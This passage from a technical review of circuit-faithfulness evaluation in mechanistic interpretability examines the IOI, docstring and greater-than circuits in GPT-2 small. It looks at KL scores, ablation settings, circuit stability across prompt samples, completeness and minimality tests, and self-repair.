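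Seven of the ten worst mixed pairs share one corrupted prompt, which defines a function with the arguments key, file, filename, files, line and expected. In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is "file", although the clean prompt contains no such argument. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso infer that components outside the circuit contribute strongly to the task and may respond only to certain inputs.

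That is possible, but the substituted signals may also be causing the failures. The corrupted prompt contains three similar names, all natural arguments for a Python function, and they could push any circuit towards "file" if enough of the network receives them. Li and Janson call this kind of harm spoofing. Every corrupted prompt was paired with all 1,000 clean ones, so the seven pairs amount to one unusual corrupted prompt rather than seven separate findings. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for a broader pattern in the docstring failures but found none that they could confirm statistically.

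### The greater-than circuit misses a preference for round numbers

The greater-than circuit's worst matched pairs are much milder. In the worst one, sanctions last "from the year 1520 to 15", and the KL divergence is 0.60 nats. The ten pairs involve only three start years:

| Start year | Model's top three | Circuit's top three | Highest KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1520 | 30, 25, 40 | 21, 23, 22 | 0.60 |
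| 1580 | 90, 85, 80 | 90, 83, 85 | 0.56 |
| 1680 | 90, 80, 85 | 90, 83, 82 | 0.54 |

The circuit's answers are all later than the start year, so it has done the task. But all three start years are round numbers, and after them the full model tends to answer with other round numbers and multiples of five. The circuit only partly reproduces this tendency. For 1520, its answers are the years immediately after.

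The original greater-than score counts all valid years equally, so answering 21 instead of 30 does not lower it. KL divergence captures the difference, but the circuit was only meant to explain how the model avoids earlier years. Its failure to reproduce the model's tendency to favor round numbers is therefore only weak evidence against that explanation.

On mixed pairs, the circuit does worst with late start years. Eight of the ten worst pairs have the clean start year 1694, and the other two have 1788. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso say they could have predicted this, because only five two-digit numbers are above 94, whereas 98 are above the 01 that ends a corrupted year. When they grouped the mixed pairs by start year, they found the same trend across the dataset, with divergence low for years such as 1705 and high for years such as 1789.

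If the model spread its probability evenly over the valid years, replacing its whole output on 1694 with its output on 1601 would give a KL divergence of ln(98/5), or 2.98 nats. The listed scores are all above 5. Real outputs are not evenly spread, so they could diverge by more than 2.98 nats, but the explanation does not account for the size of the scores.

### Some mixed-pair scores do not fit the printed outputs

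A larger problem affects the mixed pairs. For each of the ten worst pairs on a task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso print the KL divergence along with the three most likely tokens from the model and the circuit. In three of these pairs, the KL divergence is above 12 nats although the model and the circuit share the same top token:

| Task | Top token for both | Model's logit | Circuit's logit | Listed KL (nats) |
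|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Allison | 19.08 | 17.10 | 13.50 |
| IOI | Erica | 19.99 | 17.19 | 13.35 |
| Docstring | port | 20.52 | 17.82 | 12.07 |

GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the most likely token must have a probability of at least 1/50,257. Even if the full model gave "Erica" a probability of 1 and the circuit ranked it first with a probability of 1/50,257, "Erica" would add only ln(50,257), or about 10.8 nats, to the KL divergence.

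In practice, the contribution should be far lower. The circuit could give "Erica" a probability that low only if it made all 50,257 tokens equally likely, but it puts "Erica" 1.26 logits above its second-ranked token, "the". If the circuit gave "Erica" a probability of 20 per cent, for example, that token would contribute at most 1.6 nats.

Other tokens could make up the difference only if the model gave them a substantial probability and the circuit gave them almost none. The printed outputs make this unlikely. The model's most likely token is "Erica", and the next two, "her" and "the", are each less than a hundredth as likely. "The" is also among the circuit's top three.

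The same doubt applies to the greater-than list. In one pair, where raids last "from the year 1788 to 17", the model's top three logits are 28.32, 27.60 and 27.38. The circuit's top three are 28.30, 27.61 and 27.17, and the top two tokens are the same, yet the listed KL is 5.13 nats. Similar top logits do not guarantee similar probabilities, which also depend on the logits of all the other tokens. But a KL of 5.13 nats would require the circuit to spread nearly all its probability over many other tokens, or to give almost none to the remaining valid years.

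The listed scores therefore seem not to belong to the outputs listed with them. In each task, the highest listed score equals the maximum in the summary of all one million mixed pairs, so the problem may also affect the averages and percentiles. The only version of Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's paper published by February 2026, dated 21 July 2024, does not discuss the discrepancy.

The matched pairs show no such conflict. The IOI circuit gives a different name from the model, and is very confident in it, where it scores 7.07 nats, and the greater-than circuit's answers are close to the model's where it scores 0.60. The matched averages also agree fairly well with those from earlier edge-by-edge tests of the three circuits on similar pairs, which were 0.44 nats for IOI, 1.1 for docstring completion and 0.078 for greater-than.

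The matched pairs alone support the main conclusion that the IOI and docstring circuits sometimes give very different answers from the model on ordinary prompts, while the greater-than circuit does not. Only the mixed-pair scores support the claim that the circuits are several nats away from the model on a typical prompt. Much of the evidence about which objects cause failures also depends on those scores.

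The matched results also have a smaller inconsistency. The worst listed IOI pair scores 7.07 nats, but the maximum in the summary is 8.83. For docstring completion, the figures are 8.73 and 9.97. The docstring list cannot contain the ten worst of the million pairs. About 100 pairs must score above the 99.99th percentile of 7.33 nats, but only five of the listed pairs do. The listed pairs are still valid examples of failure, but the most extreme failures are not described.

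### Do romantic objects cause the IOI failures?

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the IOI prompts on which the circuit does worst involve a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in normal contexts but become active when the prompt mentions something romantic. An average score would hide the fact that the circuit lacks these components.

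The prompts contain only eight objects: a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack. Three of these could be called romantic, so chance alone would put a romantic object in about 37 per cent of the prompts. On the two lists of worst pairs, the objects in the clean prompts are:

| Object | Mixed pairs | Different clean prompts among them | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
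| Kiss | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Necklace | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ring | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Basketball | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bone, computer, drink or snack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Romantic objects appear in six of the ten mixed pairs and eight of the ten matched ones, more than expected by chance. But the mixed pairs contain only six different clean prompts. All four mixed pairs with a kiss use the same clean prompt, about Erica and Justin, with different corrupted prompts. If each clean prompt is counted once, basketballs appear as often as kisses and necklaces together. The worst mixed pair also involves a basketball.

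Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also grouped all one million mixed pairs by object and place. At the highest percentiles, the circuit did especially badly on pairs with kisses or necklaces, and also did badly on some other objects and combinations. This grouping is better evidence than a list of ten, but it still relies on the mixed-pair scores. The 1,000 clean prompts also include only about 125 for each object, so a few difficult prompts can dominate the highest percentiles.

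The matched pairs are also hard to explain this way, because the corrupted prompt mentions the same kiss or necklace as the clean one. A component that responds only to the romantic object would produce the same signal on both prompts, so replacing the clean signal with the corrupted one would change nothing. The component could explain the matched failures only if its signal also depended on the names, for instance if it represented some pairs of people as more likely to kiss than others.

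The gender of the names may also explain the mixed pairs. In all ten, the recipient has a name usually given to women and the giver has one usually given to men, while the corrupted prompts contain only names that are usually or often given to men. This contrast is at least as consistent as the romantic theme. It does not hold in the matched pairs, where seven of the ten recipients have men's names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso do not consider this explanation, and there are too few pairs to establish it.

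The corrupted prompts may also be leading the circuit to an answer that fits them better than it fits the clean prompt. In eight of the ten mixed pairs, the circuit's first choice is "them". After "Samuel and Adam went to the garden", "them" is a natural recipient for a drink from Daniel. Wang and colleagues designed the corrupted prompts to contain three unrelated names, but one of the other prompts contains "Joseph and Joseph", so it has the kind of repetition that the replacement was supposed to remove.

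A direct test would change only the object and keep the names, the place and the corrupted prompt fixed. If replacing a necklace with a computer consistently reduced the divergence, that would support the romantic explanation. Researchers could then look for the component responsible, which Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso leave to future work. They also expect the circuit to do worse on objects outside the list of eight.

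### One name order and no baseline

The IOI prompts seem to use only one order of names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a template with the recipient first and the giver second, and mention switching the names only as a possible variation. All 20 of the pairs they list follow the template. Wang and colleagues used both orders in their original test.

The prompts here all seem to name the recipient first, so repeating the first name would be enough to answer them correctly. They may also be harder than average for the IOI circuit, since Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored consistently higher on prompts that name the giver first. The results may therefore overstate how far the circuit departs from the model on a balanced set of IOI prompts.

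The KL scores also lack a baseline. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report no score for an empty circuit, with every signal replaced, or for a random circuit of the same size. An average of 0.59 nats would be impressive if the empty circuit scored 6 nats on the same pairs, but much less so if it scored 1.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) shows how such baselines help. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.55 on the paper's IOI prompts, and −3.55 when all its signals were corrupted using prompts with the names swapped. A random circuit scored −2.23, which is 19 per cent of the way from the corrupted model to the full one. Any proposed circuit should therefore score higher than that.

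A baseline matters most when comparing tasks. The greater-than circuit has by far the lowest KL divergence, but its clean and corrupted prompts may produce more similar outputs to begin with. Both prompts call for a two-digit number, and many numbers are valid answers to both. In IOI, the clean prompt calls for one particular name, which the corrupted prompt usually does not contain. An empty circuit might therefore score better on greater-than than on IOI. Without that baseline, the lower KL divergence does not prove that the greater-than circuit captures more of its model's behaviour.

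## How far does the score depend on the prompts and the test settings?

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the three circuits by replacing individual edges, at every token, with signals from a single corrupted prompt. Other reasonable tests of the same circuits give very different scores. The IOI circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference in Wang and colleagues' test, which replaced whole heads, but it recovers close to 150 per cent when experimenters replace edges instead. The choice of prompts also affects both the score of a given circuit and which circuit an automatic search finds.

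### Six choices behind a score

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test in terms of six choices. The table compares the choices used to get the 87 per cent score with those in Conmy and colleagues' edge-by-edge tests.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test | Edge-by-edge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads, MLPs, single neurons, learned features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| What to replace | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
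| Replacement signal | Corrupted prompt, average, zeros, noise | Average | Corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit does not list | Only those not listed | All |
| Direction | Overwrite clean signals, or restore them in a corrupted run | Overwrite | Overwrite |
| Where to intervene | In the circuit, or everywhere else | Everywhere else | Everywhere else |

The two tests differ in the first four rows. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

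The last two choices determine what a good result looks like. Overwriting everything outside the circuit should leave the model's performance intact, and overwriting the circuit should destroy it. In a corrupted run, restoring the clean signals inside the circuit should bring performance back, while restoring them everywhere else should have no effect. A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a circuit may be able to do the task alone, but if the model has a spare mechanism elsewhere, it may keep working after experimenters overwrite the circuit.

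### What moves the IOI score

Miller and colleagues repeated the IOI test and varied one setting at a time:

- Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially.
- Using signals from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered it. The drop was statistically clear for nodes but not for edges.
- Replacing signals at every token, including the positions that belong to the circuit, lowered it consistently.
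- Prompts that name the giver first scored higher than prompts that name the recipient first.
- Averaging over more prompts to get the replacement signals raised it.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages raised it substantially.

The edge test overwrites signals that the node test keeps, such as those that pass directly from the previous token heads to the name movers. In a post about their paper, Miller and colleagues put the edge test's score at close to 150 per cent. On a prompt where the full model's logit difference is 3.56, the isolated circuit's would be 5.34 at that score. The circuit would then make "Mary" about 200 times as likely as "John", compared with 35 times in the full model.

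Miller and colleagues reproduced the original 87 per cent by averaging over only about four prompts, and larger sets gave higher scores. They suggest that an average over a few prompts still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. Signals from a single corrupted prompt would push it even more strongly, which fits the lower scores under resampling. The public IOI code divides the requested number of prompts among the sentence templates, and Miller and colleagues suspect that the original experiments did the same by mistake.

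The score can change depending on whether we average or divide first, even when every output stays the same. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.6. If we average first, the circuit's 1.8 is 88 per cent of the model's 2.05. If we divide first, the two prompts score 75 and 600 per cent, which average about 338 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which limits the influence of prompts where the model barely prefers either name.

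Small denominators of this kind probably explain the most extreme scores, which exceeded 10,000 per cent on some individual prompts. They do not explain the whole spread, because scores for the middle half of the prompts also covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore often overshot or undershot the model on prompts that were not outliers. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average.

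### The docstring circuit under other settings

When Heimersheim and Janiak resampled whole heads, their largest circuit was about as accurate as the full model. In an appendix, Miller and colleagues show that this result depends on the test settings. The circuit did much worse when they replaced edges with resampled signals, but much better when they replaced the same edges with averages, which would have made it look more convincing than in the original test.

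Miller and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply when they kept the circuit's signals only at the token positions that Heimersheim and Janiak had specified. They conclude that the circuit does significant computation at other positions. However, some of the drop may have occurred because the list of positions is partly guesswork. The probability of the right argument also varied widely between prompts, as the IOI results did.

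In the million-pair experiment, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso replaced edges with resampled signals, which is harsher on the docstring circuit than replacing heads or using averages. Some of the docstring divergence they measured may therefore depend on that combination, although it is a fair test of a circuit that researchers have written down as a list of edges.

### When two tests ask different questions

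Two tests can give different results without either being wrong. In the compiled model that computes the proportion of x's in a list, the edge that carries only positions is part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

The choice of ablation affected a comparison of search methods. Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when they graded three methods, but all three used resampling or an approximation to it. Two of the methods also ranked whole nodes, although the correct answer was a list of edges, and all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues changed the correct answer to the edges that matter under resampling and adapted the two node methods to rank edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in a second compiled model that reverses a list.

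Miller and colleagues draw the same lesson for IOI. Zero ablation tests for the components that decide that a name should come next, but replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences does not. In the comments on their post, a reader argued that a sufficiently clear question determines the right ablation, and Miller and colleagues agreed. They also accepted a correction from another comment that averages over ordinary web text would remove much of what zeros remove, so a description of mean ablation needs to specify the prompts used to compute the averages.

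Some tests therefore disagree because they address different questions, but not all disagreements arise this way. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections at particular tokens, so a test of that description should replace individual edges at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the circuit in this way. The IOI circuit's median score under the matching test is well over 100 per cent, which is evidence against the circuit as described. The number of prompts to average over is also not part of any hypothesis about GPT-2 small, so if the score changes with that number, the experimenter needs a larger set.

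Resampling and averaging are harder to tell apart, since both remove what varies between prompts and keep what is constant. They can still give different results because a model does not respond linearly to its inputs. In the toy model used earlier, replacing S's signal to Q with its value on one of the two prompts, chosen at random, gives an average output of 44.5, while replacing it with the average signal gives 42.25.

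### A new sample of prompts can give a new circuit

The experiments above kept the circuit fixed and changed the test. The circuit itself can also vary when an automatic search finds it, because the search chooses edges by averaging each edge's effect over a sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the chosen circuit depends on that sample.

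They first measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each IOI and greater-than prompt. An edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from slopes, the variation was often larger than the average. Ranking edges by their average effect is therefore noisy, and a small change in the sample of prompts can move an edge across the cut-off.

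They used bootstrap resampling to see how this affects whole circuits. They drew 100 random samples of prompts from the original dataset, allowing repeats, and ran the search again on each. They also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts. For each pair of circuits, they divided the number of edges the two share by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them, so 1 means the circuits are identical and 0 means they have no edges in common. They also counted how often each circuit's answer differed from the model's.

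| What changed | Overlap, IOI in GPT-2 small | Disagreement with model | Overlap, all models and tasks | Disagreement with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.67 | 11% | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.88 | 3% | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.89 | 1% | 0.80 | 15% |

These circuits are very small. In a related experiment, the same kind of search kept only 20 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small. Two circuits of that size with an overlap of 0.67 share about 16 edges, so changing the sample replaces roughly one edge in five. The averages in the last column exaggerate the advantage of paraphrasing because they leave out subject–verb agreement for paraphrases but include it elsewhere. Without that task, the three rates of disagreement are about 38, 16 and 15 per cent.

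Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. This is odd, because a fresh dataset should vary at least about as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size. The datasets may have differed in size or composition, so the comparison is weak evidence for Méloux and colleagues' interpretation that the general mechanism survives changes of wording better than the individual edges survive sampling noise.

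The search settings mattered even more. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one variant of the search found a circuit with 5 edges and another found a circuit with 20. The two circuits shared only one edge (an overlap of 0.042), but they disagreed with the model almost equally often, on 10 and 11 per cent of prompts.

This may not mean that two very different circuits are equally faithful, because the scores look insensitive. On IOI in an instruction-tuned Llama model, five circuits with 3 to 12 edges all disagreed with the model on 69 per cent of prompts, and the figure changed only when the replacement signal changed. Circuits with almost no effect would produce the same pattern, and Méloux and colleagues give no score for an empty circuit that would rule this out. Their KL values are also hard to interpret. One set of IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 66 per cent of prompts but had an average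 KL of about five millionths of a nat. On the usual scale, that would require the model's top two answers to be nearly tied on most of those prompts.

The evidence that searches return different edges does not depend on these scores. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on greater-than, they obtained 330 circuits that together used 464 different edges. About half of these edges appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits. A few were much more stable, including the edge from MLP 10 to the output, which appeared in 92 per cent of the circuits, and the edge from MLP 9 to MLP 10, which appeared in 89 per cent. Both MLPs belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found by hand.

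Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small do not meet this threshold. The instability may mean that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well (non-identifiability), or only that the samples were too small.

### Repeating the recipient's name

Researchers can also test a circuit on prompts that it should get wrong according to its explanation. Wang and colleagues had tested the full model on sentences that also repeat Mary's name. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tested the circuit as well, by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the usual sentence. Another version adds a third mention of Mary.

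| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 (90%) | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

The model's confidence in Mary falls with each extra mention, as the explanation implies, although it still favors her on average. The original circuit's confidence barely changes, and it still does the task better than the model, even though the circuit's own algorithm should not be able to solve it.

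The test itself produces this success. In this position-specific version of the circuit, the duplicate token heads receive real input only from the second "John", and averages replace the signals from everywhere else, including the second "Mary". The heads therefore detect that John's name repeats but not that Mary's does, so the circuit steers away from John every time. The paper calls this "S2 hacking", because S2 is the label for the second mention of the subject, the giver. The effect is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6, which attends about equally to the second mentions of both names in the full model but more than twice as much to John's in the isolated circuit.

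Keeping the circuit's edges at every token should avoid this problem, because the duplicate token heads could then receive the second "Mary" too. The positional setting affects the score here, even though it brings the test closer to the published explanation.

The researchers searched for the components that the model uses on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, with ten extra edges for each extra mention of Mary. The original circuit has 110 edges by this count, so it makes up 92 per cent of the circuit for two mentions and 85 per cent of the circuit for three. Adding the extra edges makes the circuits less confident and brings them closer to the full model, as the last column of the table shows.

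Name order also had a large effect. With two mentions of each name, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John, the giver, came first. Previous token head 2.2 may partly explain this, since it attends about twice as much to whichever name comes first. The extended circuit's logit differences were 2.49 and 0.93, so it recovered a smaller share of the model's logit difference when the giver came first. Miller and colleagues found the opposite for the original circuit on ordinary IOI prompts, where it did better when the giver came first.

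### Circuits scored on wordings they were not found on

The reuse of all 26 heads suggests that one circuit covers many wordings. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, reached a less optimistic conclusion by searching for a separate circuit on each wording. They used these changes to the IOI sentence:

- a third person, so that two people give something to the third
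- an extra clause about the recipient, such as "Mary was talking on the phone"
- a different order for the first two names
- a passive ending, "John was given drink by", where the answer is Mary
- labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names

In the passive version, the answer is the giver instead of the indirect object, but the rule of avoiding the repeated name still gives the right answer.

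For each wording, they ran EAP-IG, the search method based on averaged slopes, on 600 prompts and kept the top 5 per cent of edges, or about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. They then scored each circuit on 200 test prompts with another wording. If *i* is the wording that produced the circuit and *j* is the new one,

shortfall = score of *j*'s own circuit on *j* − score of *i*'s circuit on *j*.

The score is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers, with an empty circuit scoring zero. A transfer fails if its score falls short by more than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this expected variation was 3 to 10 percentage points.

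Rai and colleagues compared seven pairs of IOI wordings in GPT-2 small by testing each wording's circuit on the other wording's prompts. Six pairs transferred in only one direction and one in neither. Changing the order of the first two names was enough to make one circuit fall short on the other's prompts. Across three models and four tasks, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that two different mechanisms overlap.

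For IOI in GPT-2 small, a shortfall of just over 10 points always counts as a "failure" under this rule, so a failure can be modest. Two of the wordings are also difficult for the model. It was right on 61 per cent of prompts with three people and 68 per cent of those with the extra clause, compared with at least 95 per cent of the others.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit that scores well on varied prompts can be a mixture of mechanisms, which the score does not reveal. They searched for one circuit in GPT-2 small on a dataset that was half IOI and half repeated sequences of names. This circuit scored 0.63 on each task. Circuits found on either task alone scored about as well on their own task but badly on the other. The IOI circuit scored 0.24 on the sequences, and the sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 39 per cent appeared only in the IOI circuit,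 32 per cent only in the sequence circuit and 27 per cent in both.

### Different edges, same behaviour

Makou and colleagues changed the prompts in a more limited way. Their models had to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. The rule and the layout stayed the same, and the prompts differed only in how often their words appeared in the training data. The researchers ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts from each of four frequency groups and a mixed control group.

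The circuits differed widely even within one group. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three samples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between circuits from different groups was slightly lower, by 0.01 to 0.03, than the overlap between circuits from the same group. A comparison of edges alone might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

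Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences between the groups' circuits mattered. They took the edges that all five groups shared and added the edges found for only one group. The added edges improved accuracy on the other groups by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the group they were found for. Edges that specifically handled rare words, for example, would have helped mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, edges common to at least three of the five groups achieved nearly all of the full circuits' performance. A replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

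They also checked that their method could detect a difference between mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, they confirmed by disabling attention heads and MLPs that the two rules relied on different components. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test can therefore tell mechanisms apart when they are as distinct as these.

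A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained for a circuit's own frequency group. It was statistically significant under resampling, but not under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. Makou and colleagues attribute it to the resampling. But mean and zero ablation left some circuits barely able to do the task, so a small real advantage would have been hard to detect.

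The choice between nodes and edges also affected the score here. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of a component, instead of only the edges the search had selected, the shared circuit in Pythia-1.4B became 85 percentage points more accurate, whereas keeping the extra edges lowered the IOI circuit's score. The difference in metrics may explain this. An edge test that removes something the model needs to find the answer can only lower accuracy, but it can raise the logit difference above the model's own if it also removes signals that suppress the right answer.

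### Do different measures explain the conflict?

The clearest apparent conflict concerns sentences that mention Mary twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* found that the model uses the same heads for these as for ordinary IOI sentences, while Rai and colleagues found that circuits for the two wordings did not transfer in both directions. These results are compatible, because the same heads can exchange different signals. The search methods also differed. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* started with the known circuit and looked for additions, which favours a high overlap, while Rai and colleagues ran a new search for each wording that could choose any edges in the model.

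They also define success differently. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the original circuit's 129 per cent on sentences with two Marys as a failure to match the model. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, the same score would count as a successful transfer, because a circuit can fail only by scoring below the circuit found for that wording. Rai and colleagues' results may therefore understate how often circuits behave differently from the model on new wordings.

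Token positions matter too. The ten edges added for the second "Mary" connect the input to heads already in the circuit, but at another token. Makou and colleagues kept or removed each edge at all positions together, so their method could miss such a difference. They acknowledge that they did not test for specialisation by position.

Makou and colleagues' conclusion also seems to contradict Rai and colleagues', but Makou and colleagues changed only word frequency, whereas Rai and colleagues changed sentence structure. Rare words are less likely to require a new mechanism than a third person or a passive verb. Makou and colleagues also found that some transfers worked better in one direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were right on 92 per cent of prompts with common words, but circuits found on common words were right on only 72 per cent of prompts with rarer ones. Rai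 and colleagues might well have recorded this as a one-way failure. Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

None of this explains the IOI pair that failed in both directions in GPT-2 small. The cause may be different mechanisms, or it may be the search. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance in the choice of test prompts but not in the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which Méloux and colleagues found can change the result considerably. This choice hardly affected performance on the copying task, where circuits kept 99 to 102 per cent of their accuracy on prompts from another sample. The equivalent check for IOI would be to find two circuits on separate samples of the same wording and test whether they transfer to each other.

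## Does a high score show that the model's own mechanism was found?

Even if a circuit gives the full model's answer on every prompt and under every test setting, concluding that the model itself works this way requires further assumptions. The circuit must contain every component the model uses for the task, and no idle ones. No other circuit or interpretation of the same circuit should fit the evidence equally well. The components must also behave in isolation as they do in the intact model, where they receive different signals. Each of these assumptions can fail even when the faithfulness score is high.

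### Completeness and minimality

To check for missing components, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of nodes, K, from the circuit C and the full model M. C is complete if the average logit differences of the two stay close for every K. They also tested for idle components. C is minimal if, for every node v in C, there is some set K of other nodes in C such that, after K is removed from C, also removing v changes the average logit difference by a large amount.

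"Interpretability in the Wild" gives an example that shows why the tests for completeness and minimality both remove a set of nodes, K. A model runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and needs only one of them. C₁ alone performs as well as the model. But if K is all of C₁, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model still performs as well as before because it has C₂. This large gap shows that C₁ is incomplete. The two circuits together are complete, but removing one node from C₁ changes nothing while C₂ still works, so the node looks useless. If K is C₂, removing the same node as well destroys performance, which shows that the node contributes.

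Checking every K is impractical, since the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. The 26-head circuit did better than the 13-head version when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched step by step for the worst K, they found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so the hardest form of the test gave no reason to prefer the fuller one.

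The conditions also have flaws. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* (Uit de Bos and Arcuschin, 2024) describes a toy model in which node A does the task perfectly, while two other nodes always output −1 and +1. The model adds the three outputs, so the constants cancel. A circuit that includes only one of the constant nodes gets the wrong total and scores zero.

| Circuit | Score | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
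|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 (full model) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The circuit of A and +1 is incomplete, but removing +1 makes it complete, even though the word "incomplete" suggests that something is missing. The test only removes components, so it cannot show whether adding one would help. When K is empty, the test is the same as the faithfulness test, so any unfaithful circuit also counts as incomplete.

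Minimality fails in a different way, because the test removes only one node at a time. The full model passes, since removing any single node ruins the result, yet it contains a smaller circuit, A alone, that is also faithful, complete and minimal. The two constants can be removed together but not separately. If the researcher treats them as a single node that always outputs zero, the test correctly shows that the node is unnecessary. The result therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the model, which matters for circuits that were first described as lists of heads and later as lists of edges. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin suggest testing groups of nodes for removal, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

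The example assumes zero ablation. Resampling instead replaces the output of a component outside the circuit with its output on a different prompt. A constant +1 would be replaced by another +1, so leaving out either constant would change nothing and the paradox would disappear. The paradox would return if the two outputs varied with the prompt but always cancelled, because one component's resampled output would no longer match the other's output. The IOI circuit's name movers and negative name movers partly cancel in this way.

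### Self-repair

In some networks, when experimenters ablate one component, others change their behaviour and take over its function, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Makou and colleagues distinguish it from the redundancy they found in Pythia models, where different circuits carry out the same computation without compensating for damage.

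Self-repair makes important components look unimportant. Knocking out all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5 per cent, so a researcher who judged them by that drop would conclude that they hardly matter.

Deleting nodes can also make the wrong circuit look right. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin imagine a task with two parts. Node A does one part, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other. In the intact model, B₁ does that other part and suppresses B₂. If experimenters delete B₁, B₂ does it instead, so a circuit made of A and B₂ can look right even though the intact model uses A and B₁.

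The intact model uses A and B₁. But the circuit of A and B₂ is just as faithful, because deleting B₁ also stops it from suppressing B₂. The circuit of A and B₂ also passes the minimality test. A researcher could therefore find a small circuit with a perfect faithfulness score that includes a normally inactive component in place of the one the model uses.

The completeness test rejects both of these circuits. Removing B₁ from the circuit of A and B₁ halves its performance, while the full model recovers by using B₂. Only the circuit with all three nodes passes. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin see arguments for and against requiring backups. A circuit can describe the model's ordinary behaviour without them, but it needs them to predict what happens after B₁ is disabled.

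How much self-repair a test triggers depends on the replacement signals. If B₁ suppresses B₂ equally on every prompt, resampling B₁ keeps B₂ suppressed, whereas zero-ablating B₁ lets B₂ activate. Wang and colleagues found large completeness gaps in the IOI circuit but did not establish their cause. Backups outside the circuit could explain some of these gaps, because the full model would recover from a knockout that the circuit alone could not.

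### Statistical tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces statistical tests that need no search over subsets. It applies them to the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences (induction), and two circuits in models compiled with Tracr, whose true mechanisms are known. The set-up and edge lists come from Conmy and colleagues' work on automatic circuit discovery.

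Their three strictest tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit. It fails if the data show that it wins on fewer than 40 or more than 60 per cent of prompts.
- Independence: when experimenters replace the circuit's signals and keep the rest of the model, the resulting score should be statistically independent of the intact model's score on the same prompts.
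- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To find irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed an edge from those. A circuit fails if the data show that one of its edges does not have a larger effect than 90 per cent of these random edges.

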